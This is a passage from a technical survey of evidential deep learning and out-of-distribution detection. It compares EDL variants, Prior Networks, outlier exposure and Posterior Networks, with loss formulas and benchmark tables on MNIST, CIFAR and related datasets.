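The KL penalty removes evidence from training images that the network misclassifies, which tend to lie where classes overlap. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, suspected that this makes EDL's total concentration a measure of expected error. If so, total concentration would mix aleatoric uncertainty with the epistemic uncertainty it is supposed to represent.

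They trained 90 LeNet networks on MNIST with the log loss and compared the uncertainty for each digit class with its recall, the share of its images classified correctly. The correlation was −0.9975, so uncertainty was almost exactly a linear function of the class's error rate. The correlation was −0.40 for Prior Networks, which also train on OOD examples, and −0.49 for EDL-GEN, a successor to EDL that generates its own OOD examples.

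Davies and colleagues then tried to predict the class of an input from its total concentration alone. For film reviews labelled positive or negative, a simple classifier given only this number was right 94% of the time, as often as the full model. The network had evidently learned to produce one level of evidence for positive reviews and another for negative ones. On MNIST, predictions of the digit from total concentration were right 38% of the time, compared with about 15% for the two methods trained on OOD examples and 10% for guessing.

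The experiment does not isolate the KL penalty as the cause. EDL-GEN has a similar penalty but shows a much weaker correlation, which suggests that EDL's lack of OOD training examples matters at least as much. Either way, an OOD detector based on EDL's total concentration is likely to flag familiar but difficult images along with unfamiliar ones.

### Training images with no evidence

EDL can also fail to learn its training data. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu prove that a training image contributes nothing to learning if the network gives it zero evidence for every class. Their paper extends an analysis that Pandey and Yu published in 2023.

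The reason is the function that turns a raw output z_k into evidence. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to z_k includes the slope of this function as a factor. A ReLU has zero slope for all negative outputs. Two common alternatives are the exponential, exp(z_k), and the softplus, ln(1 + exp(z_k)), a smooth version of the ReLU. At z_k = −5, both have a slope of about 0.007, which makes the gradient about 150 times smaller than it would be with a slope of 1. This slope does not depend on the label. In a softmax classifier trained with cross-entropy, by contrast, the gradient for the correct class is p_y − 1, which is near its maximum size when the network is badly wrong.

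The KL penalty cannot raise the evidence for these images, because it only lowers evidence for wrong classes and its gradient passes through the same flat part of the function. A strong penalty worsens the problem by pushing more training images towards zero evidence.

Pandey and colleagues demonstrated the effect with four MNIST images. A softmax network soon learned all four, but after 100 training steps an EDL network with ReLU outputs and no KL penalty had learned only two, and its evidence for the other two had fallen to zero. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ReLU outputs with the squared-error loss gave a test accuracy of about 36%, nearly 40 points below softmax.

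Their remedy adds the following term to the loss whenever the raw output z_y for the correct class is negative:

−(K / S) × z_y

The factor K/S is the vacuity, and it weights the image's signal to raise z_y. This weight is 1 at zero evidence and falls toward 0 as evidence accumulates.

On large training sets, most of the improvement comes from replacing the ReLU with an exponential. With the log loss, this change raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 55.5% to 75.8%, and the new term added another 0.2 points. The term matters much more when data are scarce. With five training images per class, accuracy rose from 49% to 77%.

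In the same five-image setting, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) rose from 0.633 to 0.882. However, the uncertainty score was 1 minus the largest mean probability, so the test provides little information about whether total evidence was low on the house numbers. Some of the gain also probably comes from more accurate classification, because the comparison model misclassified about half of its familiar images.

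### A smaller prior and a simpler loss

Subjective logic does not require the 1 in α_k = e_k + 1. The general form is α_k = e_k + W/K, where W is the prior weight and K is the number of classes, and EDL sets W equal to K. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, show how this can go wrong. Suppose a network outputs 100 units of evidence for class 1 in a 100-class problem and none for any other class. EDL gives class 1 a probability of only 101/200, or about 0.51. With W = 10, the probability would be 0.91.

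Chen and colleagues treat W as a setting to tune on validation data. They also remove the variance part of the squared error, which for a given mean can always be reduced by increasing S and so encourages unlimited evidence. These two changes make up a method called R-EDL. A later version, Re-EDL, also drops the KL penalty, which leaves only the error part:

sum over k of (t_k − α_k / S)²

Removing the variance part weakens the pressure towards unlimited evidence but does not eliminate it. Each wrong class has a concentration parameter of at least W/K, so the mean matches the label exactly only in the limit of infinite evidence. If W = K = 10 and all the evidence supports the correct class, the variance part is always less than a fifth of the error part.

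The objection to the KL penalty is that it affects every training image, including those the network classifies correctly. A badly written 3 may look somewhat like an 8, and a sensible classifier would register some evidence for both. The penalty pushes the evidence for 8 to zero.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last column is the average AUPR over six OOD datasets.

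| Method | Evidence for correct class | Evidence for wrong classes | Evidence on OOD images | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 283 | 1.7 | 29 | 0.823 |
| EDL without KL penalty | 1,123 | 49 | 471 | 0.845 |
| R-EDL | 70 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 0.837 |
| Re-EDL | 830 | 32 | 302 | 0.855 |

Dropping the penalty from EDL improved OOD detection more than both of R-EDL's changes did. But it also raised the average evidence on OOD images from 29 to 471. With ten classes, evidence of 471 corresponds to a vacuity of 0.02, which should indicate near certainty. The best detectors in this table rank unfamiliar images fairly well without ever assigning them high vacuity.

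The table also shows why different uncertainty scores perform almost identically for EDL. When nearly all the evidence supports one class, the parameters have the form (e + 1, 1, …, 1), and the single number e determines the largest mean probability, the vacuity, the differential entropy and the mutual information, so all four rank inputs in the same order. With SVHN as the OOD data, their AUPRs for EDL were between 0.8230 and 0.8232, so the second-order scores added nothing to the largest mean probability. For Re-EDL, the AUPR was 0.899 with vacuity and 0.878 with the largest mean probability.

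The KL penalty helps with some inputs. When Chen and colleagues added strong noise to CIFAR-10 test images, R-EDL, which keeps the penalty, detected them with an AUPR of 0.935, compared with 0.898 for Re-EDL, which drops it. Pandey and colleagues found that without the penalty, vacuity stayed low on adversarial images no matter how strong the attack was.

Re-EDL's loss depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet, so the width of the distribution does not directly affect training. Chen and colleagues attribute the method's success to the formula for the mean, which adds a constant to each class score and uses softplus instead of the exponential. They report that using this formula in ordinary classification losses improved OOD detection by more than four points over softmax. If they are right, much of the benefit comes from normalising the outputs better and does not require a second-order distribution.

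### Weights from Fisher information

The squared error penalises evidence for wrong classes heavily even when the image is ambiguous. *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) proposes I-EDL to correct this, giving each class in each image its own weight in the loss. The weights come from the Fisher information, which measures how much an observation reveals about a parameter. For a Dirichlet, the information about α_k decreases as α_k grows, so I-EDL penalises evidence for a plausible wrong class less than EDL does.

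The gains in OOD detection are uneven. Chen and colleagues found that I-EDL raised the AUPR from 0.823 to 0.850 with SVHN as the OOD data but lowered it from 0.705 to 0.689 with photographs of places. Its average over six datasets was 0.820, slightly below EDL's 0.823. I-EDL improved classification more clearly. On CIFAR-100, Yoon and Kim measured 66% accuracy for I-EDL and 46% for EDL.

### Larger output distributions

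EDL assigns belief only to single classes and to the set of all classes, so it cannot represent the opinion that an image shows a cat or a dog but certainly not a vehicle. Hyper-opinions, a more general form of opinion in subjective logic, can assign belief to any set of classes. Chen and colleagues mention a network called HENN that extends EDL in this way, and hyper-opinion EDL (2024) applies the same idea to OOD detection. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of classes, and ten classes already have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so listing them all quickly becomes impractical.

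Flexible EDL, the method of Yoon and Kim, replaces the Dirichlet with a mixture of K Dirichlets. Besides α, the network outputs mixture weights q_1 to q_K, which sum to 1, and a positive number τ. The second-order distribution is

f(p) = the sum over k of q_k × Dir(p | α with τ added to α_k)

With three classes, α = (1, 1, 1), q = (1/2, 1/2, 0) and τ = 20, the distribution is an equal mixture of Dirichlets with parameters (21, 1, 1) and (1, 21, 1). It has peaks at the corners for classes 1 and 2. A single Dirichlet with parameters of at least 1 cannot have two separate peaks. If τ = 1 and q_k = α_k / S, the mixture reduces to the ordinary Dirichlet with parameters α.

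The loss is the expected squared error under this mixture plus the squared distance between q and the label. It has no KL penalty. Yoon and Kim also use exponential outputs and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input.

Flexible EDL separated clear and ambiguous digits from clothing with an AUPR of 0.998, compared with 0.922 for EDL and 0.981 for softmax confidence. When Yoon and Kim fixed q and τ so that its distribution became an ordinary Dirichlet, the AUPR was still 0.979. About three quarters of the improvement over EDL must therefore come from changes other than the larger distribution.

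Two peaks are also a debatable description of an ambiguous digit. For a digit that could be a 7 or a 9, Yoon and Kim show one peak near each class and interpret them as hesitation between two hypotheses. Malinin and Gales would want a single sharp peak halfway between the classes, since more data would not settle which digit the writer meant. The two-peaked shape has a larger variance than the single peak, and Yoon and Kim count this variance as epistemic uncertainty.

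### A limit on evidence for the correct class

EDL's KL penalty excludes evidence for the correct class, leaving that evidence unrestrained. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* that networks therefore learn larger internal features and weights, which also produce large amounts of evidence for noise and unfamiliar images. Their method, VI-EDL, applies the KL penalty to the full vector α, including the correct class. They derive this loss from variational inference, a standard way to approximate a Bayesian posterior. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) gives a similar Bayesian interpretation, in which the weight on the KL term controls how strongly evidence accumulates.

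VI-EDL also changes the last layer. Each class has a learned prototype vector r_k, and the evidence depends on the angle between this vector and the image's feature vector h:

e_k = softplus( γ × (cos(h, r_k) − m) )

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the evidence for a class cannot exceed softplus(γ(1 − m)), and making h longer has no effect. The network learns γ and m during training, so this limit is not fixed in advance.

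Tang and colleagues also claim to prove that adding 1 to the evidence is optimal. Their upper bound on the error increases with the size of the prior, and they allow only priors of at least 1 per class, so the bound is lowest at 1. The argument does not cover the smaller values that Chen and colleagues selected, 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.

Their experiments compare most of these repairs in one setting. The first two results columns show the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the last shows the AUROC for networks trained on blood cell images and tested on abdominal organ scans.

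| Method | Change from EDL | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Organ scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | – | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Ensemble of five | – | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| EDL | – | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| I-EDL | Fisher information weights | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Re-EDL | tuned prior; no variance part or KL penalty | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Flexible EDL | mixture of Dirichlets; no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
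| VI-EDL | KL penalty on all classes; cosine layer | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

EDL's AUROC of 0.15 on the organ scans is much worse than guessing. The network usually assigned more evidence to an organ scan than to an image of the blood cells it was trained on. Tang and colleagues attribute this to unusually large feature values in medical images, which a linear output layer turns into evidence. They support this with plots of only three images, but the explanation fits the results of VI-EDL, whose evidence does not depend on the length of the feature vector. When they removed both the cosine layer and the KL penalty, the AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.94 to 0.33. When they removed only one of them, it was at least 0.82.

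The comparison probably exaggerates VI-EDL's advantage, because some of the competing networks were poor classifiers. The softmax and EDL networks classified only 83% and 82% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while VI-EDL reached 92%. Pandey and colleagues obtained 95% with the same architecture, ResNet-18, and an evidential loss. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test, VI-EDL and Re-EDL had nearly the same AUROC. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, VI-EDL wrongly accepted 66% of the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 58% for Re-EDL.

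## Prior Networks, trained on out-of-distribution examples

EDL's loss does not enforce low evidence on unfamiliar images. Prior Networks, which Malinin and Gales proposed in 2018 together with the three-level model, add that requirement. A Prior Network trains on two datasets at once, the usual labelled images and a second set that represents all unfamiliar images. It learns to output a Dirichlet sharply peaked at the correct class for the first set and a flat one for the second.

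### The two-term loss

If α(x) is the vector of concentration parameters that the network outputs for an image x, the loss is the sum of two averages:

average over training images of KL( Dir(α̂) ‖ Dir(α(x)) )

\+ average over OOD images of KL( Dir(1, …, 1) ‖ Dir(α(x)) )

The target in the second term is flat because, by the principle of insufficient reason, every vector of class probabilities should be equally plausible when nothing is known about an input. For the sharp target α̂ in the first term, Malinin and Gales set the total concentration by hand, at 1,000 for digits and 100 for CIFAR-10, and divide it among the classes according to the label.

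The target can't give all its concentration to the correct class, because the other classes would have a concentration of 0 and a Dirichlet needs positive parameters. Giving them a tiny positive concentration is not much better, because they would produce enormous gradients that outweigh everything else. The gradient of the KL term with respect to α_k is the average of ln p_k under the network's Dirichlet minus its average under the target. For a target with a total concentration of 100, the second average is about −5 if class k has a concentration of 1, but about −1,005 if it has 0.001.

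Malinin and Gales therefore smooth the target. Each wrong class gets a small mean probability ε, and the correct class gets 1 − (K − 1)ε. With ten classes, ε = 0.01 and a total concentration of 100, the target is (91, 1, …, 1). For CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house-number dataset, they also add the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which helps keep the classifier accurate.

### Ambiguous images and the direction of the divergence

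The KL divergence is not symmetric, and the 2018 loss uses the forward direction, KL(target ‖ output). *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) shows that this direction causes problems when classes overlap, and uses KL(output ‖ target) instead.

The sharp target is (ν + 1, 1, …, 1), where the target strength ν is usually 100. In a problem with two classes, for example, half of the training images of a certain kind of scrawl might be labeled 1 and the other half 7. The network's target is then (101, 1) for the images labeled 1 and (1, 101) for those labeled 7, and one output has to fit both.

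With forward KL, the average loss equals the divergence from an equal mixture of the two targets, plus a constant. This mixture has a peak at each end and almost nothing in between. Forward KL heavily penalises low output density where the target density is high, so the output must cover both peaks. A single Dirichlet can do so only with parameters below 1, and the best fit is about (0.21, 0.21).

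With reverse KL, the average loss depends on the geometric mean of the two targets. Their densities are proportional to p_1^100 and p_2^100, so their geometric mean is proportional to p_1^50 × p_2^50. This is a Dirichlet with parameters (51, 51), which has the sharp central peak that the method is meant to produce. In general, reverse KL averages the targets' parameters, weighted by how often each label occurs.

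| Case (K = 2) | Parameters | S | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous image, forward KL | (0.21, 0.21) | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Ambiguous image, reverse KL | (51, 51) | 102 | 0.005 |
| OOD image, either direction | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.19 |

Forward KL thus gives an ambiguous digit a lower total concentration than a photograph of a shoe. Malinin and Gales observed this effect with three overlapping clusters of points and OOD training points in a thin shell around them. With forward KL, mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data. With reverse KL, it was low throughout the data and high outside. This probably also explains why mutual information failed on their noisy digits in 2018.

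The effect can also appear on photographs. In *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) trained a forward-KL network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The AUROC was 0.94 with differential entropy but 0.73 with mutual information. With reverse KL, both scores reached 0.98. Malinin and Gales got 0.92 from mutual information with their forward-KL network, so the size of the effect depends on details of training.

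Forward KL also made the classifier less accurate. When trained without the additional cross-entropy loss, the classifier had an error rate of 14.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.0% for softmax and 7.5% for reverse KL. Reverse KL became the standard choice. Shen and colleagues later proved that several evidential losses that don't use OOD data are equivalent to the in-distribution term of the reverse KL loss.

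### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100 as the OOD training set. The table gives the AUROC on three other datasets, including LSUN, which contains photographs of scenes. The 2018 figures for dropout and the Prior Network use whichever score worked best, and the 2019 figures all use mutual information.

| OOD test data | Softmax confidence (2018) | Dropout (2018) | Prior Network, forward KL (2018) | Ensemble of five (2019) | Prior Network, reverse KL (2019) |
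|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.901 | 0.906 | 0.985 | 0.895 | 0.982 |
| LSUN | 0.898 | 0.909 | 0.946 | 0.932 | 0.957 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.875 | 0.892 | 0.946 | 0.903 | 0.957 |

These gains were large at the time and reduced accuracy only slightly. The 2018 network misclassified 8.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8.0% for softmax.

For MNIST, Malinin and Gales generated the OOD training images with factor analysis, a simple linear model of the digits, and increased its variance so that the samples fell at the edge of the data. The resulting network separated MNIST from Semeion with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.927 for softmax confidence. Semeion is another set of handwritten digits, which differs mainly in having no blank margin around each image. A digit classifier should recognise these images too, so the network's ability to detect the change of dataset is hardly an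 advantage here.

The comparison with softmax is also unequal, because the Prior Network was trained on 50,000 additional images. A softmax classifier can use such images too. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) proposes adding an OOD dataset to ordinary training. For classifiers, the extra loss is the cross-entropy between the softmax output and equal probabilities for all classes. Outlier exposure is the right baseline for a Prior Network because it uses OOD data without a second-order distribution.

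### Concentrations below 1

Nandy and colleagues included this baseline in their experiments. They designed their own method to address a weakness of the flat target. A familiar image that is hard to classify should produce a sharp central peak, but networks give such images a lower total concentration than easy ones. This broadens the peak, and a very broad peak resembles a flat distribution. For example, if a hard familiar image gets parameters of (10, 10, 10), its mutual information is 0.03, while an OOD image with parameters of (3, 3, 3) has a mutual information of 0.10.

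The problem should grow with the number of classes. With K classes, the reverse-KL target has a total concentration of ν + K for a training image and K for an OOD image. If ν = 100, these totals are 110 and 10 for ten classes, but 200 and 100 for a hundred classes.

Nandy and colleagues propose pushing the parameters for OOD images below 1, which concentrates the density at the corners of the simplex, a shape that a central peak never takes as it broadens. With parameters of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the mutual information is 0.84, compared with 0.03 for the hard familiar image. The flat target already separates OOD images well from confident predictions, and the new target is meant to separate them from difficult familiar images too.

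Their loss controls the mean and the total concentration with different terms. With α_k = exp(z_k) and m_k = α_k / S, it is

for a training image: −ln m_y − (λ_in / K) × the sum over k of σ(z_k)

for an OOD image: −(1/K) × the sum over k of ln m_k − (λ_out / K) × the sum over k of σ(z_k)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) rises from 0 to 1. A positive λ_in raises the logits on training images, and a negative λ_out pushes them below zero on OOD images, which makes every α_k smaller than 1. Because σ levels off at both ends, the extra term stays bounded and cannot overwhelm the cross-entropy. If both weights are zero, the loss is the same as in outlier exposure.

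A simpler method would be to keep reverse KL and lower its OOD target from 1 to 0.1 per class. Nandy and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, and the AUROC on TinyImageNet fell from 0.838 to 0.804. Some of the parameters for OOD images were above 1 and others below it, so the outputs often had a single peak, like those for familiar images.

The next table shows their results for networks trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD training set. The first two methods use softmax confidence as the score and the others use mutual information.

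| Method | TinyImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no OOD training data | 0.688 | 0.725 |
| Softmax with outlier exposure | 0.895 | 0.922 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 0.838 | 0.893 |
| New loss, positive λ_out | 0.922 | 0.950 |
| New loss, negative λ_out | 0.945 | 0.965 |

Most of the improvement over plain softmax comes from the OOD training images. On TinyImageNet, training with them raises the AUROC of a softmax classifier by 21 points, and the best Prior Network adds another 5. The reverse-KL network does worse than outlier exposure, despite its second-order output. Results for EDL, which uses no OOD data, also support this explanation. For CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, its best score gave 0.899, compared with 0.889 for softmax confidence and 0.982 for outlier exposure.

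The remaining 5 points seem to depend on the second-order distribution. When Nandy and colleagues scored the same network by its largest mean probability, the AUROC was 0.892, almost identical to outlier exposure. Moving to concentrations below 1 contributes less than the rest of the new loss, since the version with positive λ_out already gains 8 of the 11 points over reverse KL. Differential entropy is a poor score for this target. It gave the version with negative λ_out an AUROC of 0.38 on TinyImageNet and, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, 0.06, which is an almost perfectly reversed ranking.

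### When the test data differ from the OOD training data

The main objection to all these methods is that one dataset has to represent everything the classifier may meet. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) states formally that the OOD data used in training can differ arbitrarily from the real cases. The original outlier exposure paper, however, reports that what a network learns from one set of outliers carries over to unseen ones. The tables above partly support this, because their test sets were not used in training.

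But in the 2019 experiments, a Prior Network trained on CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet as the OOD set did little better than guessing at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC was 0.578, while an ensemble that had seen no OOD data scored 0.765. The Prior Network did better than the ensemble on LSUN scenes (1.000 against 0.856) and house numbers (0.848 against 0.789). Malinin and Gales attribute the failure on CIFAR-10 to the choice of OOD data and to the classifier's limited accuracy on CIFAR-100. Image resizing may also have contributed, though they did not test this. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection, while TinyImageNet and LSUN images have to be shrunk to CIFAR's size, and a network could learn to detect the traces of shrinking.

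Nandy and colleagues' experiments allow a more direct check, because they used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each as the familiar set and as the OOD training set. They also trained binary classifiers only to tell familiar images from OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the binary classifier detected photographs of textures with an AUROC of 0.997. With the two datasets swapped, the AUROC fell to 0.654. Both classifiers learn to separate the same two datasets, and textures fall somewhere between them. The swap affected their Prior Network less, but its AUROC still fell from 0.997 to 0.852.

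Even a small mismatch between the OOD images used for training and testing can affect detection. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) tested outlier exposure on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the OOD training and test images had the same type of corruption and differed only in its severity. A network trained on severe corruption detected mild corruption with an average AUROC of 0.89, but only 0.65 for the worst type. A network trained on mild corruption detected severe corruption with an average of 0.98, and 0.78 for the worst type.

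More recent work has not removed the dependence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure with natural images did not help a CIFAR-10 classifier detect MNIST digits, although digits look nothing like its training data. It also made the classifier generalise less well to images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed. As with Semeion, a network that learns to treat unusual images as unfamiliar may do the same with images it should classify.

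A larger OOD set helps if it is also diverse. *POEM* (2022) selects the most informative outliers from a large pool. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted only 1.6% of OOD images on average. According to the paper, outlier exposure may be unsuitable when the available outliers are few or very different from the training data. Errors are much more common on harder tasks. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as outliers. Plain outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 0.858 and wrongly accepted 69% of OOD images, again with 95% of familiar images accepted. The paper's own method reduced this to 64%, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.808.

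Outliers close to the training data seem to be the most useful. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) kept TinyImageNet as the test set and varied the outliers used in training. Images of house numbers helped a little, CIFAR-100 helped more, and generated images close to the training data helped most.

### Generating the OOD examples

Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models* that choosing an OOD set by hand is often infeasible for images because the space of possible inputs is so large. Their method, EDL-GEN, which this report compared with EDL earlier, makes OOD images by distorting the training images.

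Training images must be distorted by the right amount. Too little distortion leaves an ordinary training image, and too much makes the image so strange that the network learns nothing useful from it. EDL-GEN uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. A second network sets how much random noise to add to each code. Two more networks, called discriminators, are trained to distinguish real examples from distorted ones, one using the codes and the other using the images. Training adjusts the noise so that the distorted codes are hard to distinguish from real ones but the distorted images are easy to distinguish. The resulting images share the broad structure of a digit but are visibly not digits.

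The classifier then learns to separate each class from these generated images. Its output for class k approximates the logarithm of a density ratio, and the evidence is the ratio itself:

e_k = density of x under class k / density of x under the generated images

As in EDL, α_k = e_k + 1. Suppose there are ten classes and only one has noticeable evidence. An image that is 90 times as likely under that class as under the generator has evidence of 90 and a vacuity of 0.1. If the two densities are equal, the evidence is 1 and the vacuity is 0.91. A KL term also reduces evidence for the wrong classes.

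This gives evidence a definite meaning, which it lacks in EDL. If all classes are equally common, the total evidence is K times the ratio of the training data's density to the generated images' density. Paplhám and colleagues' result on the best possible OOD score implies that ranking inputs by total evidence would be optimal if real OOD inputs came from the generator. Real OOD inputs do not, so the method still depends on a choice of OOD distribution, although the choice is now automated. In tests with small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sensoy and colleagues report better uncertainty estimates than those from EDL, dropout and ensembles.

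In *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020) train a generator jointly with an evidential classifier and raise vacuity on the generated samples. They distinguish vacuity from dissonance, the uncertainty caused by strong evidence for several classes at once. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) describes a related method that trains for high vacuity on OOD samples and high dissonance near the class boundaries.

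Real OOD samples are still needed, even though artificial ones can be generated. Nandy and colleagues chose real datasets because they considered them more practical and effective than artificial outliers. Generating samples is also harder outside images. Davies and colleagues left EDL-GEN out of their text experiments because its method of generating OOD samples does not transfer easily to language. Their Prior Network for film reviews used Amazon book reviews as the OOD set.

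## Evidence computed from the density of training data

Prior Networks and EDL-GEN learn where evidence should be low from examples of unfamiliar inputs, real or generated. Density-based methods don't need such examples. They estimate how densely the training data fill a space, and assign more evidence to inputs where the density is higher. A probability density must integrate to 1, so raising it on the training data lowers it elsewhere.

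### Posterior Networks

An ordinary Bayesian update of a Dirichlet needs label counts, which a new image does not have. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) replaces them with an estimate of how many training images of each class lie near the new image.

"Nearby" means close in a learned space with few dimensions. An encoder, an ordinary neural network, turns the image x into a short latent vector z (six numbers by default). For each class k, a separate normalising flow gives p(z | k), the density of that class's training images at z. A normalising flow starts from a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and reshapes it through a series of invertible steps until it fits the data. Because each step is invertible and its effect on volume is known, the density at any point can be calculated exactly and the total probability stays 1.

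The network multiplies each density by N_k, the number of training images in the class, and adds a flat prior:

α_k = 1 + N_k × p(z | k)

The product is the evidence e_k, which Charpentier and colleagues call a pseudo-count. It is roughly the number of training images of class k per unit of latent volume around z.

Suppose there are ten classes with 5,000 training images each.

| Class densities at z | Evidence | S | Vacuity | Largest mean probability |
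|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for one class | 100 | 110 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 for each of two classes | 50 and 50 | 110 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 0.0002 for one class | 1 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 0.00000001 for one class | 0.00005 | 10.00005 | 0.999995 | 0.10 |

The densities of all other classes are negligible in each row. An image between two classes has the same vacuity as a clear one, as it should, and only its mean shows the ambiguity. Vacuity rises from low to high as the density falls by a factor of 100, and changes little if the density falls further.

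The evidence for all classes, integrated over the latent space, adds up to the size of the training set. Charpentier and colleagues call this total a certainty budget. A Prior Network has no such limit, so it can assign high evidence to any unfamiliar input that its OOD training set did not cover.

### The loss and the original experiments

The encoder and the flows train together on the loss

ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) − λ × (differential entropy of the Dirichlet)

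The difference of digamma values is the expected cross-entropy that Sensoy and colleagues considered for EDL, also known as the uncertain cross-entropy. The entropy term favours flatter distributions, but its weight λ is only 0.00001. When class 1 is correct, the loss before the entropy term is 0.09 for the first row of the table and 2.83 for the last, and the entropy term changes the difference between them by about 0.0002. Evidence therefore stays low away from the data mainly because of the normalised density.

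An ablation supports this. Charpentier and colleagues left two of the eleven classes in Sensorless Drive, a dataset of electrical measurements from motors, out of training and used them as OOD data. The full method detected them with an AUPR of 0.89, compared with 0.83 when the loss was ordinary cross-entropy, 0.31 without the flows, and 0.51 for an ensemble.

The results on photographs were less decisive. With a VGG-16 convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, total evidence detected house numbers with an AUPR of 0.78, against 0.54 for dropout. The Prior Networks in this comparison did worse than dropout, but their only OOD training data was uniform noise. On the usual, larger CIFAR-10 training set, the Posterior Network scored 0.756 using total evidence, and an ensemble scored 0.751 using the variance of its predictions. When both used the largest mean probability instead, the ensemble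 scored 0.80 and the Posterior Network 0.76.

### Inputs far from the data

The formula for α_k guarantees high vacuity wherever the latent density is low, but an input far from the training data may still have a latent vector close to theirs. In *Natural Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021) prove a result about the inputs themselves, with the same construction that Hein and colleagues used to show that ReLU classifiers become overconfident.

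Along the line of points ax, where the factor a keeps growing, the encoder eventually becomes linear:

z = a(Vx) + c

The matrix V and the vector c no longer change. Unless Vx is zero, z goes to infinity. A density with a bounded slope must tend to zero there, because otherwise it would have infinitely many bumps of some minimum size and could not integrate to 1. The evidence therefore tends to zero, and the Dirichlet returns to the flat prior.

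The theorem has three conditions:

- The encoder must be piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. Layer normalisation breaks this condition.
- The rows of V must be linearly independent, so that Vx is non-zero for almost every x. If every unit in some layer outputs zero, for example, the latent vector stops moving and so does the evidence.
- The density must have bounded derivatives. For Gaussian mixtures and radial flows, a simple kind of normalising flow, the proof works without this assumption.

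Since the class densities of a Posterior Network are usually radial flows, the argument carries over to it.

In a 2020 test of this kind of input, Charpentier and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, then fed them pictures of clothing with values up to 255. The Posterior Network detected these with an AUPR of 1.00, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble and 0.09 for a Prior Network trained with noise. This confirms the theory, although a one-line check on the range of pixel values would catch the same images. The theorem doesn't give the distance from the training data at which evidence falls, so it offers little reassurance that evidence will be low for unfamiliar photographs with normal pixel values.

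### A single flow for all classes

A Posterior Network for 1,000 classes needs 1,000 flows. The Natural Posterior Network has one, which estimates the density p(z) of all the training data in the latent space. A linear layer with a softmax separately predicts class probabilities q_k from the same latent vector, and

α_k = 1 + B × p(z) × q_k

The flow sets the total evidence, and the softmax divides it among the classes. The designer chooses the constant B, the certainty budget. Replacing the Dirichlet with other distributions lets the same scheme also predict continuous values and counts.

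On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network than VGG-16, Charpentier and colleagues found that the Natural Posterior Network's single flow did about as well as the Posterior Network's ten. Total evidence detected house numbers with an AUPR of 0.78 for the Natural Posterior Network and 0.79 for the Posterior Network, while an ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 0.83. The Natural Posterior Network reached 0.82 when scored by the entropy of its predicted class probabilities, so entropy worked better than density-based evidence on this test. On photographs of celebrities' faces, the two scores were within 0.01 of each other.

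The method processed a batch of 4,096 images in 76 milliseconds, compared with 89 for the Posterior Network and 362 for the ensemble. An ensemble of Natural Posterior Networks loses this speed advantage but raises the AUPR on house numbers to 0.83. It adds up its members' evidence, so an image to which they all assign little evidence still gets a nearly flat Dirichlet.

### Density added after training

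The two previous methods train the density together with the classifier, whereas *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) adds it afterwards. Its method, Density Aware EDL, trains a network with the EDL loss and exponential outputs, so that α_k = exp(logit_k). After training, it uses Gaussians instead of a normalising flow to model the density. It fits one Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class, which requires only their means and covariances, and sums the Gaussians, weighted by class size.

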